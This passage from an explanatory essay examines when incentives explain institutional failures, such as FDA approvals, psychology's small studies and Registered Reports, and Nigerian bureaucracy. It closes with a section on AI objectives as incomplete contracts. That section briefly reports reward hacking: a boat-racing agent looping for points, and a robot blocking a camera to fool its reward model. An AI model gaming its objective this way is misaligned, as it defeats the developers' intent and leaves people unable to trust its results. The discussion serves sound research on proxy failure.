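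Deadlines changed the FDA's incentives again. Since 1992 companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA has had target dates for finishing them. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, much as departures from English emergency departments bunched just before the four-hour target. Drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that Congress had not intended this result, "but reputation turns out to be a very big incentive for agencies" (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008).

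### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA's approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows that officials do not always prefer to refuse. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Fuller data then showed a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

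The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets it judge drugs for serious diseases by a proxy for patient benefit. The drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help them. Three of the advisers resigned in protest, and a congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with Biogen. The company announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

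Officials afraid of blame could safely have refused approval, since the advisers had already given them reasons to. Carpenter's account fits better, because Alzheimer's patients are numerous and well organised, and some of their groups had campaigned for approval. But the officials may also have sincerely believed that patients with a fatal disease and no drug to slow it would accept poor odds. Two later drugs that clear amyloid did modestly slow the disease in trials, so clearing amyloid was not an absurd proxy. This single approval rules out the simplest account, in which the FDA always refuses approval, but it can't show that the agency is usually lax.

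### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently moved towards faster approval on less evidence, though not steadily. In June 2025 it launched a voucher scheme to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that match "national priorities". Seven drugs had won approval this way by June 2026, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials*. By then, patient and industry groups had asked the agency to pause the scheme, complaining that it was secretive about how it chose drugs and that senior officials interfered.

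Accepting one trial instead of two is a larger change. The FDA traditionally wanted two good trials, but since 1997 Congress has explicitly allowed it to accept one with other confirmatory evidence. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing each trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. How much protection patients lose when only one is required therefore depends on how good the confirmatory evidence is.

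Early in 2026 the FDA's leaders announced in a medical journal that one trial would become the default. Draft guidance published on 22 June goes less far. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) says that it does not explicitly endorse a single-trial default and leaves the agency's review divisions a lot of discretion. A second legal commentary, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), says that the guidance shifts the focus to one trial. It also says that the guidance allows some flexibility about the 2.5% error rate, which Isakov and colleagues would want for the deadliest diseases.

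Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the number of studies behind each approval had already fallen since 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one. He worries that this weakens the evidence that new drugs are safe and effective.

The FDA's handling of two gene therapies shows how much can depend on who is in charge. The agency had told uniQure that its existing trial of a Huntington's disease treatment could support an application. Under commissioner Marty Makary, it demanded a new trial with a sham procedure for comparison. Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the division responsible, both left in spring 2026, and the agency dropped the demand in June. It also reopened the path to approval for REGENXBIO's Hunter syndrome treatment, which it had turned down in February. In BioSpace's *FDA’s uniQure, REGENXBIO reversals could bolster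 other near-term rare disease applications* (2026), a former FDA official attributes the new direction to Prasad's departure.

Neither the law nor the difficulty of identifying patients harmed by a refusal had changed in those few months. The new officials may have had different political instructions, or may just have judged the evidence differently. Anyone looking only at the incentives built into the job would have missed the reversal.

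### What bureaucrats want

*Public-choice theory* assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests, much as buyers and sellers do. The economist William Niskanen gave its best-known account of officials in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), arguing that bureaucrats try to maximise their budgets because their pay, power and prestige grow with them. The legislature that funds a bureau knows what the work is worth but not what it costs, so the bureau can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

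Suppose inspections cost 4 each, and the legislature values q of them at 10q − q²/2. The value of one more inspection, 10 − q, falls to its cost of 4 at q = 6, so six inspections are best, for a net value of 18. But the legislature will accept any offer worth its cost if the alternative is no inspections. The bureau can therefore propose 12, which are worth 48 and cost 48. This is twice the best number, and it reduces the net value to zero.

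Later evidence has weakened this theory. A 1991 collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion reported that bureaus do generally ask for more money, but the link between a bureau's growth and its officials' pay or careers is weak. Legislatures can also investigate costs and cut requests. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often prefer interesting policy work in a small office to managing a large budget, which would help explain why British officials in the 1980s went along with splitting up their own departments. In the 1991 collection, Niskanen himself dropped the assumption that officials maximise their total budget and proposed instead that they maximise the part they can spend as they like.

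In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson paid more attention to what managers can see. He asked whether they can observe what their staff do, and whether they can observe what it achieves. The answers give four types of agency:

| Type | Can managers observe the work? | Can they observe the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | An office that pays pensions |
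| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | A school |

Wilson expected procedural agencies to judge staff by whether they follow the rules, since nobody can tell whether the rules work. In coping agencies, managers tend to concentrate on whatever they can measure, which can lead to the effort diversion described earlier. He also noticed that agencies sometimes turn down chances to grow. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, which would have brought it money and staff but might have corrupted its agents.

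The FDA doesn't fit neatly into one row, because people can often observe the results of approving a drug but seldom the results of refusing one. In the 1970s, its officials behaved much as Wilson would expect of a procedural agency. Seidman reports that they defended their decisions by pointing to a sound process, and one admitted that consulting outside experts was partly a way of "broadening responsibility". This makes the aducanumab decision more surprising, since the FDA went against its advisers and so gave up the protection they had offered.

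### Why failures persist

*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives three reasons why an institution may go on working badly even when everyone can see the problem. Decision-makers may gain nothing from a better decision, or may even lose by it. They may be unable to get reliable information that someone else has. Or the system may be stuck because no one can improve it alone, although everyone could by changing together.

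One of Yudkowsky's main examples is the intravenous feeding of babies who can't absorb food. The standard American formula took its fat from soybean oil, and many of these babies developed liver disease. From 2006, doctors in Boston reported that a European formula based on fish oil seemed to reverse the disease, but the FDA had not approved it when he wrote. He argues that babies kept dying because nobody who could change the standard treatment had enough to gain by changing it.

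The FDA approved the fish-oil formula in 2018, which supports his view that it was worth having. But the evidence came largely from comparing treated babies with earlier patients, who may have differed in other ways, so some of the delay reflected reasonable doubt. Doctors could also get the formula for individual babies with special permission, so the system was less rigid than it appeared.

Yudkowsky's other example is the Bank of Japan, which he says cost the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. Its governors would not have become richer if Japan had, and outsiders who knew better could not profit by correcting them, as they could by buying an underpriced share. Yudkowsky had agreed with the economists who criticised the bank, and felt vindicated when it reversed its policy in 2013 and the economy improved. Employment rose, so the new policy may well have helped.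 But growth over the following years averaged only about 1% a year, and inflation stayed mostly below the bank's 2% target until 2022, so a loss of trillions is hard to demonstrate.

Yudkowsky uses these cases to argue that an informed amateur can sometimes know better than the experts. Gregory Lewis, a doctor, disagreed in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, also published in 2017. He thinks people should generally defer to the balance of expert opinion, because those who consider themselves exceptions are usually wrong. Poor incentives among experts don't answer this objection by themselves, because a blogger who criticises a central bank may have as little to gain from being right as the central banker does.

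### Two universities that hire by journal

Yudkowsky's third cause is easiest to see in a small game. Two universities each choose whether to hire by the prestige of the journals candidates have published in or by reading the candidates' work. If both hire by journal prestige, each gets a payoff of 2.

A university that judges researchers by reading their papers spends staff time worth 1 and gets slightly better researchers, also worth 1. If its rival judges them by the journals they publish in, the university that reads has fewer papers in famous journals, so funding worth 1 moves to the rival. Its payoff falls from 2 to 1, and the rival's rises from 2 to 3. If both read, no funding moves, and researchers no longer have to write for the famous journals. Suppose their better work is worth another 2 to each university. Both then have a payoff of 4.

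| | B uses journals | B reads |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses journals** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 1 |
| **A reads** | A gets 1, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

When both universities use journals, switching alone lowers a university's payoff from 2 to 1, so neither switches. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. This holds even if both universities know that journal prestige is a poor proxy and prefer the other outcome.

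When both read, a university that goes back to journals drops from 4 to 3, so reading is also an equilibrium, and neither needs a penalty to stay there. The difficulty in getting there is that each must trust the other to read. If A thinks there is a probability s that B will read, reading gives A 1 + 3s on average and using journals gives it 2 + s. A should read only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A joint commitment to change by a fixed date, like the European agreement on research assessment, can help if each member believes that the others will keep to it.

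A promise would not be enough if the rewards were slightly different. Suppose the only university still using journals got 5 instead of 3, because it could attract most of the other's funding. Then each university would do better with journals whatever the other did. Both would want an agreement to read, but each would also have a reason to break it, so somebody would have to enforce it. A reformer needs to know which game the universities are playing before choosing a remedy.

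The psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected many cases of the second kind in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $700 a month if they all pay $300 to filter their waste. A farm that switches off its filter earns $999 and costs every other farm only $1, so the farms switch off their filters one after another until pollution wipes out everyone's profit. Alexander names this sort of competition, in which people give up whatever they value to gain an advantage, after Moloch, a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. He doesn't think it always goes that far, because it slows down when resources are plentiful, when there are physical limits to what people can sacrifice, when competitors have to please customers, or when a government or an agreement can make everyone keep the filters on.

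## Testing an incentive explanation against its rivals

Incentive explanations are easy to invent, because almost anything an institution does will benefit somebody inside it. Experimental History's *Incentives are for losers* calls the diagnosis of bad incentives "basically tautological". If a grant panel funds safe projects, a critic can say its members fear blame. If it funds a wild idea, the critic can say they want credit for a discovery, and if it divides the money evenly, that they want to avoid a quarrel. A critic who can explain every possible decision this way learns nothing from the panel's actual decision.

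Suppose an observer initially sees a 30% chance that fear of blame drives the panel. If a fearful panel would choose safe projects 80% of the time and any other panel only 20% of the time, a safe choice should raise that 30% to 63%. But if other panels would also choose safe projects 80% of the time, because their members think those projects are better, the observer should stay at 30%. To test the incentive explanation, the observer needs to find behavior that it predicts and other explanations don't.

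### What the rivals predict

People may do poor work because they lack skill or money, or don't know their methods are bad. They may be working as their profession taught them to. They may honestly disagree about the goal, like a teacher who drills grammar because she believes children need it most. Or the institution may attract people who like to work that way. The best way to tell an incentive explanation from these others is to change the reward and nothing else.

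| Explanation | What happens if only the reward changes | What else would change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | People soon act differently, especially those with most at stake | Little else |
| Lack of skill or money | People try harder, but results barely improve | Training, staff or equipment |
| Ignorance | Little changes at first, because people think their methods are sound | Information |
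| Professional culture | People change slowly, and differ by where they trained | New habits in training |
| Honest disagreement about the goal | People comply but object, and those with nothing at stake object too | Persuasion, or a clear decision about the goal |
| The kind of people attracted | Existing staff carry on, and output shifts as people join and leave | Different recruitment |

These predictions are clearest in the first few months. Later, a larger reward gives people who lack knowledge a reason to learn and managers a reason to buy equipment. It also changes who wants the job. When Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched from hourly pay to pay per windscreen, output per worker rose by 44%. The economist Edward Lazear (2000) needed records on individual workers to separate the causes. He found that about half of the rise came from the same people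 doing more, and much of the rest from changes in who joined and who stayed.

Real reforms seldom change only the reward. English hospitals, for instance, got much more money in the years when they faced harsh targets.

### Small studies in psychology

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. The usual explanation is that journals prefer positive results and researchers need publications, so researchers try several analyses until one is significant (*p-hacking*) or present a hypothesis they formed after seeing the data as if they had predicted the result.

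Ignorance and habit can explain part of the problem too. Jacob Cohen warned about low statistical power in 1962, after calculating from a year of articles in a leading psychology journal that the average study had only a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The reviews that Smaldino and McElreath collected show that power did not improve in the decades that followed.

Incentives could also produce small studies. Suppose a lab can recruit 128 volunteers. It can run one study with two groups of 64, or two studies with 32 people per group. If the effects are real and of medium size, the large study has an 80% chance of a significant result, and each small one has about a 50% chance. On average, the two small studies together yield about one significant result, compared with 0.8 for the large study. A researcher who understood statistical power might therefore still run small studies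 to publish more.

Most researchers didn't fully understand statistical power. Bakker and colleagues (2016) asked 214 research psychologists to judge the power of some study designs, in a survey where nobody gained by being wrong. When the expected effect was small, 89% overestimated the power. Researchers who understood power but were cutting corners to publish would have given more accurate answers. Incentives may still explain why so few had learned to judge power accurately.

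Money may matter as well. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that studies had higher power if they were funded by a US federal scheme that required researchers to calculate power. The scheme provided money and also imposed a rule, so this doesn't show which one helped.

*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* blames professional culture. It points out that people have discussed psychology's problems for over 50 years, and argues that the field's mindset is to pursue publishable results rather than solve them. Culture would explain why the warnings had so little effect, but so would rewards that stayed the same. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case where the rewards changed.

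### Registered Reports

A *Registered Report* is a paper that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, usually before collecting data. Reviewers suggest changes, and if the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the researchers find, so a positive result no longer helps them get published.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis each paper tested. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

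To see how odd 96% is, suppose that a share π of hypotheses are true, that studies detect true effects with power W, and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive by chance. If researchers report everything honestly, then:

Share of positive results = πW + 0.05(1 − π)

Even if every study had perfect power, 96% of the hypotheses would have to be true. If every hypothesis were true, average power would have to be 96%, about twice what Cohen found for medium-sized effects. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which raises the share of positive results somewhat. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are true so often and that their studies almost never miss the effect.

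The comparison has a selection problem, because researchers choose which format to use. A promise of publication is most valuable to someone testing a hypothesis they doubt, and careful researchers may like the format more than careless ones. Many of the Registered Reports also repeated earlier studies. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) reports that the share of positive results among Registered Reports rises to about 50% when these repeat studies are excluded.

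Researchers may choose safer hypotheses for ordinary papers, and this selection could explain much of the gap between the formats. With 90% power, a 44% share of positive results implies that about 46% of the hypotheses were true. But selection can't explain how ordinary papers reached 96%, because at that power only about 90% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true.

Journals that publish Registered Reports may also have stricter policies in general. O'Mahony therefore compared papers from the same journals and period, and counted every hypothesis instead of just the first. On average, the results fully or partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. The gap is smaller but still large. Her comparison can't rule out differences in the authors or in how doubtful their hypotheses were.

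Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, offers an unusual way to address the problem of doubtful hypotheses. A parapsychology journal began offering an early version of Registered Reports in the 1970s. *Registered reports*, an analysis of the journal's papers, found that 8.4% of the tests in Registered Reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in ordinary papers. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, which is within the margin of error for the Registered Reports. In that case, researchers writing ordinary papers couldn't have got more significant results by choosing true hypotheses about psychic powers, because there were none. Some tests concerned other topics, but allowing for this did not remove the difference. Researchers who chose Registered Reports may still have been more careful.

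### Whether the reward made the difference

Registered Reports also give authors expert advice on their methods before they start, so a better result might come from added skill. *Preregistration* is a useful comparison because researchers post their plan publicly before collecting data, but no journal promises to publish the results, so they still gain from a positive result.

Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with similar ones that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%. But 55% of the preregistered studies included a power analysis and their median sample was 216 people, compared with 23% and 116 people for the others.

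The evidence tentatively suggests that ignorance and habit explain the small samples, and incentives explain the missing negative results. Planning appears to increase sample size, while removing the reward for positive results appears to reduce their number. But researchers choose whether to preregister, and conscientious ones may have used larger samples anyway. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a study in which plans written on forms that recommended a power analysis did not lead to larger samples. They also counted results differently from Scheel and colleagues, who found far more positive results in ordinary papers.

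Preregistration does seem to reduce positive results in one setting. *Study preregistration* found that 16% of preregistered hypotheses in a parapsychology registry were significant, compared with 46.6% in papers without preregistration. These registered studies only had to post their results, while those that van den Akker and colleagues examined had all appeared in journals, which may have filtered out negative results.

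If editors reject negative results, the published share of positive ones will be high even if no researcher responds to incentives. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) avoided this problem by following 221 survey experiments from the start, including those that were never published. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one. Some said they had dropped null results because they saw no chance of publishing them. So researchers do respond to what they expect journals to reward, even before an editor sees the paper.

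A randomised trial would deal with the selection problem. Center for Open Science's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes one in which researchers get early access to a large international survey if they agree to be randomly assigned either to preregister or to submit a Registered Report. Both groups plan ahead, but only the Registered Report group can have a paper accepted before the results are known. Journal reviewers also advise that group, so the trial will not completely isolate the effect of that reward. The Center promotes both practices, so trials by other teams would also be useful. At a conference in June 2026, SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* still described the evidence on the format in psychology as limited.

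Incentives are therefore a good explanation for missing negative results, but a weaker one for small studies. Changing only the reward might lead to more honest reports of studies that are still too small to find much.

### Whether incentives excuse anyone

In *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2018) objects to colleagues who admit to a bad practice and then blame the system, because that excuse could be used to justify anything. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, fabricated data for more than 50 publications and blamed the pressure to publish. His colleagues were under similar pressure and did not accept the excuse. Yarkoni concludes that researchers can resist incentives to do what they believe is wrong, so they are also responsible for smaller offences such as hiding failed studies.

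Yarkoni adds that people who blame incentives rarely have evidence that honesty would harm their careers. Most doctoral students will never get a permanent research post, and he guesses that cutting corners might raise someone's chance of getting one from 7% to 11%. He has met at least half a dozen researchers who promised to do better once they had secure jobs, and as far as he knows, none of them did. Habit would explain that, but incentives could too, since Yarkoni notes that senior researchers still need publications for their students' careers.

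Rohin Shah, a computer scientist, disputes the essay point by point in *Tal Yarkoni*, an online discussion of it. He thinks people can sensibly follow rules of thumb about what helps a career without proof, and that we should especially expect them to follow incentives when competition is fierce. The average gain from cutting corners may be small because most candidates have no chance either way, but he guesses that for someone who does become a professor, it might have raised the odds from 20% to 80%. Neither man has data for his figures. Shah also argues that nobody can fight every bad incentive at once, so people should choose a few to fight and put up with the rest, though he does not extend this to faking data.

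The best reply to Yarkoni is that incentives can explain behaviour without excusing it. A commenter on his essay pointed out that incentives need not corrupt anyone, because they can favour people who were already willing to compromise. The natural-selection model of science works this way. Slate Star Codex's *Financial Incentives Are Weaker Than Social Incentives But Very Important Anyway* (2019) makes a related point, that if nobody had alarms, almost everyone would still leave your house alone, but it would take only one burglar to rob it. Similarly, most scientists could resist temptation while the few who didn't won a growing share of the jobs.

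Yarkoni can accept all this. In his replies to comments, he says only that people should take some responsibility, even when cutting corners is their best option. He is right, and a researcher who hides failed studies has still done something wrong. But appeals to conscience are a poor remedy if the people who follow them are the ones who lose their jobs.

### Autonomy and monitoring in Nigeria

Evidence from Nigeria suggests that closer monitoring and stronger rewards can be a mistake, though analysts who blame poor public services on officials' incentives usually recommend them. Rasul and Rogger (2013), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied 4,700 public projects, mostly construction, run by 63 civil service organisations. They used independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project was complete, and surveyed officials about how their organisations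 were managed.

Organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy, meaning how much discretion officials had, completed 18% more of their projects' work, while those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring completed 14% less. IGC (2014), a policy brief on the study, reports that the link between autonomy and completion was stronger where more officials said they had observed corruption. If officials mainly needed monitoring, we would expect the link to be weaker there.

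Because the engineers were independent, officials could not simply report a half-built clinic as finished. But nobody assigned the management practices at random. Ministers may watch an organisation closely because its projects are failing, and may leave officials alone because they are capable. The policy brief says that autonomy increases completion, which is more than the study can show. Rasul and Rogger, in *Managing bureaucrats*, more cautiously call what they are studying "correlates" of good public services.

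Rasul and Rogger suggest that monitoring in Nigeria went with worse results partly because officials had many tasks and the rewards were badly aimed. If so, officials were still responding to incentives by diverting effort, as teachers can when only some of their work counts. Olken assigned road audits in Indonesia at random, unlike the monitoring in Nigeria, and found that they reduced missing spending. An engineer who digs up a road is checking something close to the goal, whereas a supervisor who demands more paperwork may only be using up time. The Nigerian results count against the assumption that more monitoring is always better, and they are a reason to ask what a manager monitors.

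### Copying the form of a working agency

Some agencies look well run but can't do the job. The development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews call this *isomorphic mimicry*. They borrow the idea partly from biology, where a harmless snake may gain protection by looking like a venomous one. An agency can gain money and legitimacy by copying the laws, offices and procedures of successful agencies elsewhere, without acquiring the ability to make them work. Andrews has used the example of Uganda, where anti-corruption laws once scored 99 out of 100 in an international assessment, yet corruption remained widespread.

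This is partly an incentive explanation, because donors and governments reward the appearance of reform, which they can see more easily than its results. But it also involves a lack of capacity. If a donor offers a government with no trained buyers more money for a working procurement office, the donor will probably get a new procurement law and a better organisation chart, because those are the only changes the government is able to make.

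In Rajasthan, India, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) evaluated a scheme that monitored government nurses with time-stamping machines and cut the pay of those who were often absent. Attendance rose at first. Then local health officials, unwilling to keep the penalty in force, excused more and more absences, and by 16 months the scheme had no effect, even though the machines were still there. The nurses had turned up more when it affected their pay, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for their absences.

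An investigator can tell mimicry from ordinary shirking by asking staff to perform the task once, with help and a good reason to succeed. Staff who were shirking should manage it, but those who lack the capacity will still fail, and they will need practice and training before stronger rewards are likely to do much good.

### A checklist for incentive explanations

Before using the table below, an analyst should write down who makes the decision, what that person stands to gain or lose, and which observations would count against the explanation. The checks on timing, stakes and individual behaviour usually matter most, because their results are the hardest to account for with the rival explanations. Random assignment strengthens the evidence from any of the checks.

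| Check | Raises confidence in incentives | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Someone made it before seeing the output, and it could have failed | The same story would fit the opposite output |
| Stakes | Records show who gains or loses, such as a pay rule or a dismissal | The only evidence of a motive is the output itself |
| Timing | Behaviour changes soon after the reward does, and changes back if the reward ends | The change began earlier, or never came |
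| Differences between people | Those with most at stake change most, as in Chicago's low-achieving classrooms | People with nothing at stake behave the same way |
| Individuals | The same people change what they do | Output changes only as people join and leave |
| Knowledge | People know the better method but don't use it | They make the same mistakes when nothing depends on it |
| Ability | They do the job well when it pays | They fail even with a strong reason to succeed |
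| Other remedies | Training, money and information make little difference | One of these works while the reward stays the same |
| Unrewarded outcomes | The rewarded measure moves much more than a similar unrewarded one | Both move together, as they might after better training |
| Views about the goal | People privately admit that the output is poor | They defend it even when they have nothing to gain |

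## AI objectives as incomplete instructions

Explaining proxy failure by incentives requires someone who stands to gain or lose. An AI system has no salary or career at stake, but proxies can still fail because developers shape its behaviour by rewarding a measure. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the system's internal settings, often billions of numbers, to raise its score on that measure. If the score leaves out something the developers want, training does not directly reward the system for providing it.

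### Where the score comes from

The oldest way to give an AI system an objective is to write a *reward function*, a rule that gives points for particular outcomes. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. OpenAI wanted the system to race, but it learned to circle repeatedly, hitting a group of targets that earned points, and never finished the course.

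Nobody can write a rule for a helpful answer or a good joke, so developers use a reward model fitted to people's ratings. This adds two sources of error, because the ratings depend on what raters notice and like, and the reward model only approximates the ratings. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera.

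For programming and mathematics, developers can often use automatic tests, which run a program or check an answer. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, but a test covers only what its author thought to check. A program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or impossible for anyone else to maintain.

The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective that captures what people want. Solving it would not be enough, because training never satisfies its objective perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise insects from photographs taken among leaves, then fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. It fails because the developers had too few kinds of photograph. The objective of naming insects correctly was fine, so this was not proxy failure.

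### The comparison with contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. In theory, an employer could write a *complete contingent contract*, which states what the worker will receive for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long considered this impossible in practice, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Even a simple promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out that the peas shouldn't be rotten.

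Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook some circumstances, decide that covering others isn't worth the effort, or want something that no known technique can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a wrong reward function is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", not just the result of bad engineering.

Incomplete contracts still work because other institutions fill the gaps. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward for each box, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover would walk round the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she knows that a court might make her pay for the damage, that her employer might fire her and warn others, and that she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations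 *implied terms*. They also protect the mover, since no court would expect her to finish the job if her employer had locked her out.

Designers can't replace all this with a rule against breaking things. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors need urgently, the mover should probably sacrifice the vase. If the patients hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would hurt their recovery, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think an AI system needs two abilities that people already have. It has to predict what a community would consider wrong in a particular situation, and count that against an action when choosing what to do. They model the second ability on guilt and shame, because fines and dismissal are hard to apply to a machine.

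The first ability has become much easier to build since 2018. Language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing can usually explain why a mover should avoid a vase. But a system can make that prediction without acting on it. If its developers then reward it only for moving boxes, further training may favour speed over care. They could add a score for respecting norms, but it would be another proxy.

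Another remedy economists propose for some incomplete contracts is selling the business to the agent, who then bears all the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an AI version, in which a system's rewards depend on the wider results of its work. For example, Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas. Penalizing the system for bad publicity and lost users would have given it some incentive to avoid this mistake, even if nobody had anticipated it. But publicity and user numbers are also proxies, and they may not reflect harm to people who never complain.

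### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

The vase is a single omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what happens to omitted features in general.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, s1 to sL, and people want more of each. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits how much they can have. Every feature uses up some of the resource and has a minimum value. The designers give a robot a proxy that increases with some of the features and leaves out at least one.

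If the robot optimises this proxy until it settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a measured feature. That would raise the proxy, so the robot couldn't have finished optimising.

This argument depends on every omitted feature using resources. It doesn't apply to a feature that improves along with a measured one without needing extra resources, as science marks seem to have improved along with reading in Andhra Pradesh.

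Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers measure only revenue and quality. Suppose the website starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that neither can fall below zero, and that the system trades both away at the same rate:

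| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well because the website lacks revenue and quality. After the midpoint, each gain in the proxy does more harm than good. But if the designers could measure three of the four features, the total would end at about 17.3, which is higher than at the start, so omitting a feature doesn't always leave people worse off.

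Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising a proxy will push total value below any level you name if some omitted feature can fall low enough and a condition called *compactness* holds. Compactness requires that, for any level of value, the states that reach this level and that the resource constraint allows form a closed, bounded region. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than the level you chose.

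### When the outcome is worse than the start

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about omitted features but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for proxy failure because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

In his main example, the true value is x + y, which could stand for happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is x alone. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. A system that maximises x will reduce y to 0. Since 2^0 is 1, 2^x can then rise to 19, which makes x, and therefore the true value, about 4.25.

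Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, and the system gives up y only when it has to:

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last quarter of a unit of x means losing two units of y, and the world ends up worse than it started. But if it starts at x = 2 and y = 2, the total value rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether optimisation will do harm. The theorem applies only if y can fall far enough. If y's minimum were −10 instead of 0, the total value would end at about −5.7.

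Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we measure true value as 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks every state exactly as x + y does, so maximising x still leads to the same poor outcome. But the value stays above 0 however far y falls, so the set of states with a value of at least 0 is unbounded and therefore not compact.

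Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. When it holds, a system that drives every omitted feature to its minimum must miss the best outcome. The condition holds from both starting points, because y is 3.32 in the best state.

*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Optimising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, the highest true value possible with y at 0 is 4.25. This is below the first starting point's value of 6 but above the second's value of 4, so Actual Balance holds only at the first. Neither condition depends on how we scale true value, so the change that broke compactness doesn't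 affect them.

Actual Balance is useful because people can try to judge whether it holds, though it may seem to assume what it should prove. It is the condition that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the present, and the earlier theorem implies that the feature will be lost. A university department that rewards the number of papers could ask whether it would prefer its present research to any number of papers of no significance. If it would, maximising the count will eventually do harm. Neth's results don't show how soon, because, like the theorem, they concern only where optimisation ends.

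### Protecting features, changing the proxy and stopping early

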